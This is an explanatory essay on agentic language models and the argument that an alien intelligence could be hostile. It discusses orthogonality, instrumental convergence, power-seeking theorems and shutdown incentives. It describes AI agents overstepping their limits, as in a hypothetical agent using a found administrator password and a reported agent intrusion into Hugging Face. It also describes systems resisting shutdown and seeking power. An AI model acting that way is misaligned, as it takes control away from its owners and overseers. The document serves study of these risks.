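# Agentic large language models and the worry about intelligence unlike our own

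## How agents differ from chat models, and what "non-anthropocentric" means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text is likely to continue. Most people know these programs as chat models, which answer a person's message and leave the person to decide what to do with the answer. An agentic large language model, or agent, is a language model inside software that lets it run programs, open web pages, change files and send messages. It receives the result of each action and picks the next one, sometimes for hours without anyone looking at the individual steps.

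Some philosophers and AI researchers fear that an intelligence unlike our own could come to pursue goals hostile to human interests, and that the ability to act would make those goals dangerous. This worry is older than agents, but agents give it practical importance because they can act. How well founded it is depends on how human-like agents are, and on whether being unlike humans makes a system hostile to them.

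### From predicting text to earning a score

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.1 if p was 0.9, and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The model picks up grammar and geography because they help it predict text, without anyone programming them in. It also picks up a good deal about how people plan, plead and lie, because these are common in human writing.

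A newly pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training makes it useful. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025), developers usually first train the model further on prompts paired with good answers, then adjust it towards what users and society find acceptable, often with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, something scores them, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

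The score can come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that "reasoning models" such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 depend on automatic checks. These models go through an extra stage of post-training, with worked examples and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a machine can verify. They write out a chain of thought, which is text produced on the way to an answer or an action. An automatic check rewards a model for getting the result by any route, whereas pretraining rewards it for resembling human text.

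### One request, two systems

Ordinary software turns such a model into an agent. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. The harness is the code around the model. It builds the prompts, processes the answers, runs the tools, tracks the state of the work, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without human guidance.

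Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a chat model to find out why the website is slow and fix it. The model lists likely causes (oversized images, no caching, a slow database query) and may include some commands for telling them apart. The owner runs the commands and pastes in the output. The model replies that the database is probably the cause and suggests adding an index, which lets the database find rows without reading a whole table. The model can't change the website itself, so the owner decides whether to add the index, ask a colleague first, or drop the matter.

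With an agent the same request might go as follows (the figures are invented).

1. The harness assembles a prompt that contains the goal in the owner's words, standing instructions from the developer, and a list of tools with the format for using each.
2. The model reasons in its chain of thought: the cause is unknown, so measuring comes before changing anything.
3. The model then writes a tool call, a line in the agreed format that requests a loading test of the home page. This line is still only text. The harness recognises the format and runs the test.
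4. The observation comes back: six seconds to load, five of them spent waiting for the database. The harness puts this result into the next prompt.
5. The harness updates the memory. It keeps the record of what has happened so far and, when the record grows too long for the model to take in at once, condenses it or saves notes to a file. The weights normally stay as they were throughout the run, so what the agent "remembers" is text that the harness supplies again.
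6. The harness calls the model for the next step, and the cycle starts over. The agent reads the database log, finds the slow query, adds the index and repeats the loading test. After some thirty rounds the page loads in under a second, the model reports that it has finished, and the loop stops.

The case changes if the agent's database account can read tables but not alter them, and a configuration file the agent has just opened contains the administrator's password. The owner's request did not mention passwords. A chat model could at most recommend using the password, and the owner could refuse. The agent's text is itself the command that uses the password, so the owner has no separate recommendation to refuse. Researchers call it misalignment when a system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers or users did not intend. A case like this requires no strange aims, because the agent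 is pursuing the goal that the owner gave it.

The two systems differ in several respects at once:

| | Chat model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Waits for a message after every answer | Continues until it finishes, fails or hits a limit |
| Tools | None, or a few such as web search | Programs, files, browsers, accounts, other services |
| Memory | The conversation | The record of the run, plus notes that may outlast it |
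| Length of task | One answer | Tens to thousands of steps |
| Explicit goal | The latest question | An objective that stays in force over the whole run |
| Contact with other agents | Rare | Common, as helpers, reviewers or counterparts |
| Who carries out the action | The person who reads the answer | The harness, at the model's request |

The last row matters most for the worry about hostile goals, because the person reading a chat model's answer is a safeguard, though an unreliable one. That safeguard weakens as the number of agents grows. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT, agents at OpenAI came to work 5.7 eight-hour "agent days" per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That is about 46 hours of machine activity a day for each researcher, more than anyone can read along with.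 By mid-October, more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once.

An agent's behaviour depends on its harness as well as its model. The same model can run in several harnesses. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, describes the model running both in OpenAI's own Codex harness and in that of Devin, another firm's coding agent. OpenAI attributes a 1.9-fold gain in speed on one set of web tasks to both the new model and an updated harness. When an agent does something alarming, the explanation should include the tools and permissions its harness supplied as well as the model's weights.

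### Agency comes in degrees

The line between the table's two columns is blurred in practice. A chat model that searches the web already runs a short loop. A coding agent that asks for approval before every command has tools but little autonomy, though it gains a great deal when approvals are switched off.

Definitions of an agent also differ. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as anything that performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt how it acts. Plaat and colleagues define agentic LLMs as those that reason, act and interact, though they also review systems that lack one or two of these abilities. They describe a stricter tradition too, in which agency involves identity, control and the capability to act on one's own goals or will. They take an easier test to apply from reinforcement learning: an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions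 influenced the world differently.

A competent website agent passes that test. If the index had made the page slower, the next loading test would have shown it, and the agent would have removed the index. The chat model's advice would have stayed the same until the owner came back to complain, though one could say that the chat model and the owner together form an agent. Passing the test does not show that a system has a will, or goals beyond the one in its prompt. Agents in the narrow sense plainly exist. When people disagree about whether a model "wants" anything, much of their disagreement is about whether it is an agent in the demanding sense.

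### How long a task agents can finish

The most widely used yardstick for agents comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon expresses an agent's ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An agent then attempts every task about six times. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, which one can write as

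P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time that a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon: at t = h the chance is exactly one half. The choice of 50% flatters the agent. With β = 1, an agent whose 50% horizon is 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours, and if the curve held that far out it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of under ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, on the ground that they would take many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure.

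By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to its chart in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. Its next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and uses a wider set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account of the result from The Information, which says that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Those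 figures are second- and third-hand, so "about a week" is best taken as an order of magnitude.

People often misread the measure as the time an agent can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The measure also doesn't cover all intellectual work. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week, and METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Models did poorly on the tasks in the November report that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

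Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold improvements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically wrong by as much as one person's time differs from another's. The trend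 is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, though the doubling time could also change if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

Naam raises a sharper objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares METR's chart with figures from inside AI companies. He finds that on real work, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 41 and 33 times as long. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that, by OpenAI's own numbers, its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March, and 35% of those that would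 take four to eight. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, far short of a week. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for code that serves models to users.

Part of the gap exists because an OpenAI researcher who knows the project needs less time for a task than METR's newcomer would. Naam cites estimates that this could account for as much as a factor of ten. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve. But he is right that the benchmark does not represent ordinary office work. The disagreement matters less to the question of danger than it might seem, because the time horizon measures how often agents succeed, and an agent that fails at a long task has still acted along the way with whatever permissions it had.

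### Why the number of steps matters

Imagine an agent that takes a harmful action with a probability of 0.1% at any given step. The figure is only for illustration. In a single exchange such a risk looks tolerable, but over n independent steps the chance of at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

which gives about 1% for 10 steps, 9.5% for 100, 39% for 500 and 63% for 1,000. To keep the chance below 1% over 500 steps, the agent could afford no more than about one harmful action in 50,000 steps. A chat model with the same rate would make a bad suggestion as often per answer, but each suggestion would have to get past a reader before it did anything.

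The 39% figure assumes that steps are independent, which is a simplification. METR's data suggest that failures cluster. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR notes, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Harmful actions may cluster in a similar way. If one task in ten contains a temptation, such as the password in the configuration file, and the rate of harmful actions is 1% per step in those tasks and zero in all others, the average rate is still 0.1%. But the chance that a randomly chosen run of 500 steps includes a harmful action falls to about 10%, while in the tempting tasks it rises to 99%. With an average rate of 0.1%, the overall chance for 500 steps must be between 0.1% and 50%, however the steps depend on one another, so 39% is near the top of the possible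 range.

Steps also affect one another. The model can build on a mistaken belief that entered the record at step 40 when it reaches step 41, and an agent that finds one route blocked may try routes it would not have tried first. But a test or a monitor can catch a bad action and stop the run. Thousands of agents may also share the same weights, so a situation that makes one go wrong is likely to make many go wrong. Multiplying probabilities leaves out all these effects, but it does show why a rate of misbehaviour that would be negligible in conversation may matter in an agent.

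### Two senses of "non-anthropocentric"

The points above hold whether or not the agent resembles a human being. The fear of an alien intelligence adds a claim about what kind of thing is acting, often expressed with the word "non-anthropocentric", which has two meanings. It can mean that the system differs from humans in its parts, its history or the way it arrives at an answer. It can also mean that the system's goals give no weight to human interests. The ambiguity comes from the word "anthropocentric" itself. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defines anthropocentrism as the belief that humans are the central and superior entity in the universe, which concerns whose interests count. It adds a usage from psychology that concerns what minds are like, in which anthropocentric thinking is the habit of understanding unfamiliar creatures by analogy with people.

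An intelligence can be non-anthropocentric in one of these senses but not the other. A con artist has a human mind but gives no weight to his victims' interests. An octopus, whose neurons sit mostly in its arms, is built very differently from a person and has no concern for human welfare, yet hardly anyone worries about octopuses because they can do people little harm. There is no undisputed example of a mind that is unlike ours and cares about us. It seems clearest to use "non-anthropocentric intelligence" only for the first meaning, intelligence not built on the human pattern, and to ask separately whether a system's goals give weight to human interests.

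A system's make-up has many dimensions. In "The structure of the space of possible minds" (1984), the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman proposed a space of possible behaving systems with many discontinuities in it. He argued that it is fruitless to look for one boundary between things with minds and things without, and he also rejected a smooth scale from thermostat to human. He thought it more useful to describe in detail how systems resemble each other and how they differ. On this view, "how human-like is it?" has no single answer, because a system may be close to people in one respect and remote in another.

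Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist who took up Sloman's phrase, drew a simpler map in his essay "Conscious exotica" (2016), with likeness to humans on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. The exotica are possible beings with a large capacity for consciousness that are very unlike us. Language models are hard to place on this map because their conversation is human-like but the process that produces it is not. "Role play with large language models" (2023), by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I have thought of an object" has one in mind, but a chat model can write the same sentence without having settled on one. At the end of the game, it names an object that fits the answers it has given, and if the user regenerates that last reply, it may name a different object that also fits.

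Agents complicate the demonstration, because an agent could write the object in its notes at the start and keep to it. The harness would then provide a consistency that the model alone lacked. Agents would still differ from humans in other ways, such as having no body or childhood and running as thousands of copies at once. Pretraining is a reason to expect some similarity, because it forms the model almost entirely from what people have written.

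Both meanings of "non-anthropocentric" concern the system, whereas anthropomorphism is an observer's mistake of ascribing human qualities to a thing without good grounds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a model by Spatola and colleagues that splits anthropomorphism into three separate processes: attributing thought, attributing emotion, and animism. An observer can make any of these mistakes about any system, however it is built. A user who believes the website agent takes pride in its work is anthropomorphising, and so is a critic who expects it to resent its orders.

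Millière and Rathkopf describe the opposite mistake, anthropocentric bias, which is judging language models by human standards without showing that those standards apply. One form, auxiliary oversight, is treating every failure on a test as proof that the model lacks the ability, when something incidental may have caused the failure. In one of their cases, people had outperformed language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. Given a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. In another case, models that could solve puzzles of the type "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" did much worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Some took this as proof that the models could not reason by analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless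 they have a tool such as a Python interpreter. A harness can supply that tool, so tests on a chat model may understate what the same model can do as an agent.

The second form, mechanistic chauvinism, dismisses an ability because the system achieves it in a non-human way. Millière and Rathkopf's example is addition. A model that had learned a general method would be competent at it even if no person adds that way, whereas a model that had only memorised a huge table of sums would not. They deny that a system must resemble humans to have an ability, and hold that whether a model has one is a matter for experiment. One may object that humans are the right standard, because human cognition is the only undisputed case of thinking in language and models learn from human data. Millière and Rathkopf accept that standard as a place to start looking, but not as a condition for having an ability.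 Their view seems right, and it gives us a reason not to be complacent, since an agent could carry out a long plan well without thinking as people do.

Knowing that a system has an unfamiliar make-up is not enough to predict which plans it would pursue. A non-human competence can still be useful to people, as a general method of addition would be. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, allows for both hostile and benign aims. The persona selection model holds that an assistant is one of the human-like characters that a language model has learned to simulate. If so, present systems are closer to people than their machinery suggests. It remains an open question whether a mind that is not built on the human pattern would therefore tend to give human interests no weight.

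## The argument that a mind unlike ours could be hostile to us

The main argument for fearing an unfamiliar mind is older than large language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a self-taught AI theorist, drafted a chapter on how little people can assume about artificial minds, published in 2008 in a collection on global catastrophes. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, listed aims he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the two theses on which most later versions of the argument rest. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies the argument to systems that companies grow by training. These authors write mainly about superintelligence, a system far better than people at reasoning and planning, and only indirectly about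 today's agents.

Put together, their texts give an argument with five premises:

1. The range of possible minds is far wider than the range of human minds, so we cannot find out what an AI would want by imagining ourselves in its place.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is the orthogonality thesis.
3. Developers who train a system do not choose its final goals directly, and most of the goals it could end up with give no weight to human interests.
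4. Agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. This is instrumental convergence.
5. A system far better than people at planning could achieve those aims against human opposition.

The conclusion is that such a system would probably do people enormous harm, even if it had no ill will toward them. The argument needs all five premises, and some are less certain than others. Someone who gives each an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, should give all five together about a 33% chance. That is far from certainty, but it is still a serious risk for harm on this scale.

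### How much the width of mind space proves

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with a point from biology. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them independently, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten. Complex machinery can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly every member has nearly all the parts, which is why people everywhere share the same basic emotions. We can understand other people by imagining ourselves in their place because they have the same machinery. An AI need not have it, and Yudkowsky thinks that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He illustrates the mistake of assuming that other minds work like ours with old science-fiction covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress, where the artist has unknowingly given the insect a man's tastes.

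Because the space of possible minds is so wide, we can't reassure ourselves that any intelligent being would be rather like us, but the width alone is no reason for alarm. Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) warns against claiming that all minds do something, or that none do. A trillion bits can specify up to two to the power of a trillion minds, and any one of them could be a counterexample to such a claim. Some of those minds would be kind. In the 2006 chapter he also criticises people who go straight from what an AI could do to what it will do, whether they predict that AI will wipe us out or that it will cure diseases. We also can't infer from the width of the space which part of it developers will reach, and companies that start from human writing are not choosing at random.

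The historian Yuval Noah Harari accepts something close to this premise but bases a different worry on it. In "Nexus" (2024), he suggests reading "AI" as "alien intelligence" because these systems increasingly reach decisions and produce ideas in ways unlike ours. He worries largely that banks, courts and governments will hand decisions to systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. That could go badly even if the systems had no goals of their own, so his worry does not depend on the remaining premises.

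### Why indifference would be enough

The argument is that a mind could act against people without hating them. Bostrom's examples of final goals are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi and making as many paperclips as possible, none of which involves people. But a system with the goal of calculating more digits of pi could use more computers, material to build them and electricity to run them, and people are already using the land, the power stations and the metal. People may also try to switch the system off. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might be threats to such a system and "certainly constitute physical resources".

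Conflict over resources may not show at first. Bostrom allows that people might arrange things so that a system whose goal is to calculate pi gets the most digits by helping them. But the system would stop helping as soon as it expected to get more digits by getting rid of people, even though its goal had not changed. Good behaviour in one situation is therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave in a very different one, unless we know why it behaved well.

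The website agent that finds an administrator's password is a small example of this, since it could use the password without wanting to harm the owner.

### Whether a brilliant system could have a pointless goal

The orthogonality thesis holds that a very intelligent being could pursue almost any goal, even making paperclips for eternity, though many people feel that such a being would see this as silly. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a search for good plans can serve any goal. He admits some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

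Bostrom also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. That may make him irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom uses the example to argue that a system can lack whatever philosophers demand of a fully rational being and still be very good at achieving its goals. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, a system might plan very well without fully grasping them.

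Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to the thesis on different grounds in "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality" (2022). They argue that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its defenders mean general intelligence when they predict that a system will escape human control. This is human intelligence scaled up, and it includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having, so it is not obvious that such a system would keep a foolish goal. When they defend orthogonality, they mean only skill at finding means to a goal. Orthogonality is plausible in that narrower sense, but a system that cannot reflect on its goals may not be the unstoppable superintelligence they predict.

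Müller and Cannon are right that the argument has to keep to one meaning of "intelligence". Defenders usually choose the narrow one and reply that it is dangerous enough, since raising money, writing software and outmanoeuvring opponents all depend on finding effective means to an end. They can also grant that the system is able to reflect, because being able to question a goal is different from having a motive to give it up. The system would have to judge its goal by some standard that it already cares about. Yudkowsky similarly says that he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because at present he doesn't want people to die. A con artist may understand his victims' moral objections and still cheat them. The reply seems good enough to save the thesis as a claim about what is possible.

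Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, and he does not infer from it how easy any of them would be to build. When Yudkowsky put a list of premises to the economist Bryan Caplan, Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found Yudkowsky's other statements of the thesis too full of jargon to say whether he agreed. The fact that AIs are not automatically nice is a weak reason for alarm by itself, since cars are not automatically safe either. The danger depends on which goals developers are likely to produce in AIs.

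### What kind of goals training would produce

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim about present methods is that engineers grow an AI rather than design it as they once would have designed a program. The engineers understand the training process that adjusts billions of numbers, but not what the numbers end up doing. Training rewards outward behaviour, and many different sets of internal aims could produce the same good behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour in circumstances that training never covered.

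Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite comparison is with evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors to pass on their genes, but their descendants invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. People still have the appetites that used to go with reproduction, but can now satisfy them in ways that don't serve it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained systems to acquire similarly odd preferences, and they argue that very few such preferences would be best satisfied by a world full of healthy, free people. Yudkowsky expressed a similar fear in 2006, when he described researchers who combine working algorithms into a system they don't understand and still believe it will be friendly.

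The comparison with evolution is suggestive but loose. Selection acts on a brain only through genes and only once a generation, whereas training adjusts the network itself after each batch of examples. Selection also produced parents who love their children, so even a crude process can produce motives that fit what it selects for. Still, nobody can currently determine a model's final goals, if it has any, from its weights, so developers must judge by its behaviour.

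AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, points out that the classic argument treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. A language model instead learns by imitating people, so its goals should roughly resemble human ones, as its reasoning does, and in conversation they seem to. Bostrom had already listed inheritance from a human template as one way to predict an AI's motives, though he warned that the motives could be corrupted in the process. He was thinking of a detailed copy of a particular brain, and a model trained on the writings of millions of people is a much rougher copy.

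Imitation is a good reason to reject random draws as a description of chat models, but a weaker one for agents. The essay itself notes that the extra training of reasoning models resembles that of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and could pull the models' goals away from human ones. In May 2025, the essay also described it as hard to imagine GPT-5 counting its paperclips over and over while it consumed the world. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which is a harder case for the essay's argument.

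The AI Frontiers essay extends the older argument by claiming that human-like goals would not make us safe. People have human goals, yet they rob one another and fight wars because they compete for scarce things and cannot trust one another. AI systems with ordinary human motives could compete with us in the same way. Whether either side resorted to force would depend partly on what it expected of the other. Salib and his co-author therefore want institutions as well as better training. They propose that the law let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits, so that these systems have something to gain from peace. The proposal is strange, and property would also give an AI some of the resources that proponents of the classic argument fear it will want. But the diagnosis does not depend on the remedy. If it is correct, even an AI with entirely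 human motives could come into conflict with us, so the case for danger does not need the premise that an AI's goals would be alien.

### Whether different goals lead to the same means

Omohundro calls the shared aims "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He argues that a system that pursues goals will try to improve itself, guard itself against harm and acquire resources, and that almost every such system will protect its goals from modification. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Bostrom is also more cautious, predicting only that many intelligent agents will pursue these aims in many situations, and he lists reasons why some would not. For instance, an agent might change its own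 goals to win a partner's trust, and an agent without easy ways of gathering resources might not find gathering them worth the effort.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this into mathematics. A small example contains the main idea. An agent can let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, S. Or it can stay on and then bring about whichever it likes of three other outcomes, A, B and C, at no extra cost. Give each of the four outcomes a value between 0 and 1, drawn at random and independently of the others, and let the agent choose the outcome with the highest value. Before the draw nothing distinguishes S from the rest, so each outcome has the same chance of coming top:

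P(shutdown is best) = 1/4

P(staying on is best) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4

So 75% of random goals favour staying on, even though none of them includes a wish to survive. This is because the agent reaches three of the four outcomes it might want by staying on.

One can get the same answer by swapping values. Take any goal that makes shutdown best, and exchange the value of S with that of each other outcome in turn:

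| | S | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Shut down |
| S and A exchanged | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Stay on |
| S and B exchanged | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Stay on |
| S and C exchanged | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Stay on |

Each goal that favours shutdown can be matched with three that favour staying on, with no goal matched twice. Four distinct values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 6 of these favour shutdown while 18 favour staying on. If staying on leads to n outcomes instead of three, the share of assignments that favour it is n/(n+1), or 99% for 99 outcomes.

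Turner and colleagues define the power of a position, roughly, as the best value an agent could obtain from it, averaged over many possible goals. In the example, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and staying on has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Their theorems cover much larger environments that are finite and fully observable. They show that avoiding a shutdown state tends to be the best policy for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, whenever the agent could settle in several other states instead.

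The argument from the theorem to real systems depends on what "tends to" means. Turner and colleagues take a reward function, rearrange its values over the states in every possible way, and count how many rearrangements favour each choice. The count gives a probability only if every rearrangement is equally likely. They note that some may be likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. Suppose that developers succeed nine times out of ten in making a system value shutdown on request above everything else, and that the goal is random otherwise. Staying on is then best in only 7.5% of cases. If developers instead reward persistence without thinking about shutdown, the figure could rise above 75%.

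The 75% also depends on how one counts outcomes. If the agent cares only about whether a report gets written, A, B and C count as one outcome and the share falls to 50%. An agent that cares only about the very next state gains nothing from the choice that comes after it, and in the kind of setting that Turner and colleagues describe, it would be equally likely to prefer either direction. The example is best taken as a warning about long-term goals that nobody has shaped with shutdown in mind, not as an estimate of how often a language model would resist shutdown.

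Another limit is that real agents do not find perfect policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that agents can tend to seek power without them. The decision process only has to be "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. In the game Pac-Man, if the player can die at once or go on to reach a cherry or an apple, then for each setting that leads to death there are two altered settings that lead to fruit. A process that always chooses death, whatever its settings, is not retargetable, and the result does not apply to it. Designers could therefore avoid the result with a system that people can direct to any task but that accepts shutdown whatever its settings. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that the reward used in training need not become the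 trained agent's goal, so counting reward functions does not directly count the goals of actual models.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random and asks what follows from ordinary decision theory. He finds that rationality biases the agent towards keeping its desires, as Bostrom thought, and towards choices that leave less to chance, which Bostrom's account omits. It also biases the agent towards early choices that open up more later choices, because more plans include them. But those plans are often less predictable, which counts against such choices. Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

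Suppose that in the worked example shutdown remains certain, but each of the other three options is a gamble between two equally likely results, each with its own random value. The expected value of a gamble is then an average of two draws, and averages cluster near the middle, so a gamble is less likely than a single draw to be the best option. If the values follow a bell curve, staying on is best for about 70% of goals, down from 75%. With a hundred equally likely results per gamble, the figure is about 53%. In this case uncertainty reduces the advantage of staying on without reversing it. According to the AI Frontiers essay, Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence has "grains of truth" but that calling catastrophe the default outcome is a vast overstatement. That seems a fair verdict on what can be shown from rationality alone. Bostrom's side could reply that a more capable agent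 would be less uncertain about its plans, which would restore some of the advantage.

Other philosophers question particular aims on the list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it currently has, so an agent that has dropped a goal is not irrational for failing to pursue it. One reply, which Southan quotes, is that people will probably build systems that judge the future by their present preferences, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that are not. If so, designers are likely to build in goal preservation whether or not rationality requires it. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom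 never explains what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that two leading accounts, one based on raising probabilities and one on fit, do not imply dangerous convergence.

The aims on the list can also conflict. Salib has argued that a rational AI might decline to build a more powerful successor because it could not be sure that the successor would share its goals. Human developers have the same problem with AI. The AI's drive to protect its goals would then limit its drive to improve itself.

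In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that machines would not want to preserve themselves, because survival instincts and the urge to dominate come from our evolutionary history, not from intelligence. This is a good answer to people who expect an AI to resent its masters, but a weaker one to Turner and colleagues, who cite LeCun and Zador as opponents and whose agent has no instincts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replies with the example of a robot sent for coffee, which cannot fetch it if it is dead and so has a reason to preserve itself.

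In a debate with Russell, LeCun answered that such a robot has no reason to resist once it has delivered the coffee. Bostrom would disagree, at least for some designs. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking whether it had made 32, and could gather resources for further checks, as long as checking carried no penalty. Suppose instead that the agent begins with a 1% doubt, that each check removes 90% of the remaining doubt, and that each check carries a penalty of one millionth of the value of success. The agent then stops after four checks, whereas without the penalty it would never stop. So LeCun is right about tasks that have a natural end and sensible penalties, and Bostrom is right that a limited goal is no protection by itself. The designer still has to build in the penalties, and they have to cover the things people care about, which is harder than penalizing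 electricity use.

In "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), Russell and his colleagues suggest another way to remove the incentive, which is to make the machine unsure what people want. If a planned action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, acting without asking is worth 0.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for a human who knows the true value to either let it proceed or switch it off is worth 0.6, so the machine gains by leaving the switch alone. But if the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 0.1, and the machine does better by going ahead. The machine has an incentive to accept shutdown as long as it thinks the human knows something it doesn't.

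### Whether such a system could get its way

A system with dangerous aims still needs the means to achieve them. Yudkowsky thinks people underrate intelligence because they picture a clever professor who is bad with money, when they should compare humans with other species. Humans had no impressive claws or teeth, and nothing about them on the savannah suggested that they would one day build tanks. They beat lions by inventing ways to compete that lions could not match. On this view, an AI that surpassed us by a similar margin would find methods we had not thought to guard against.

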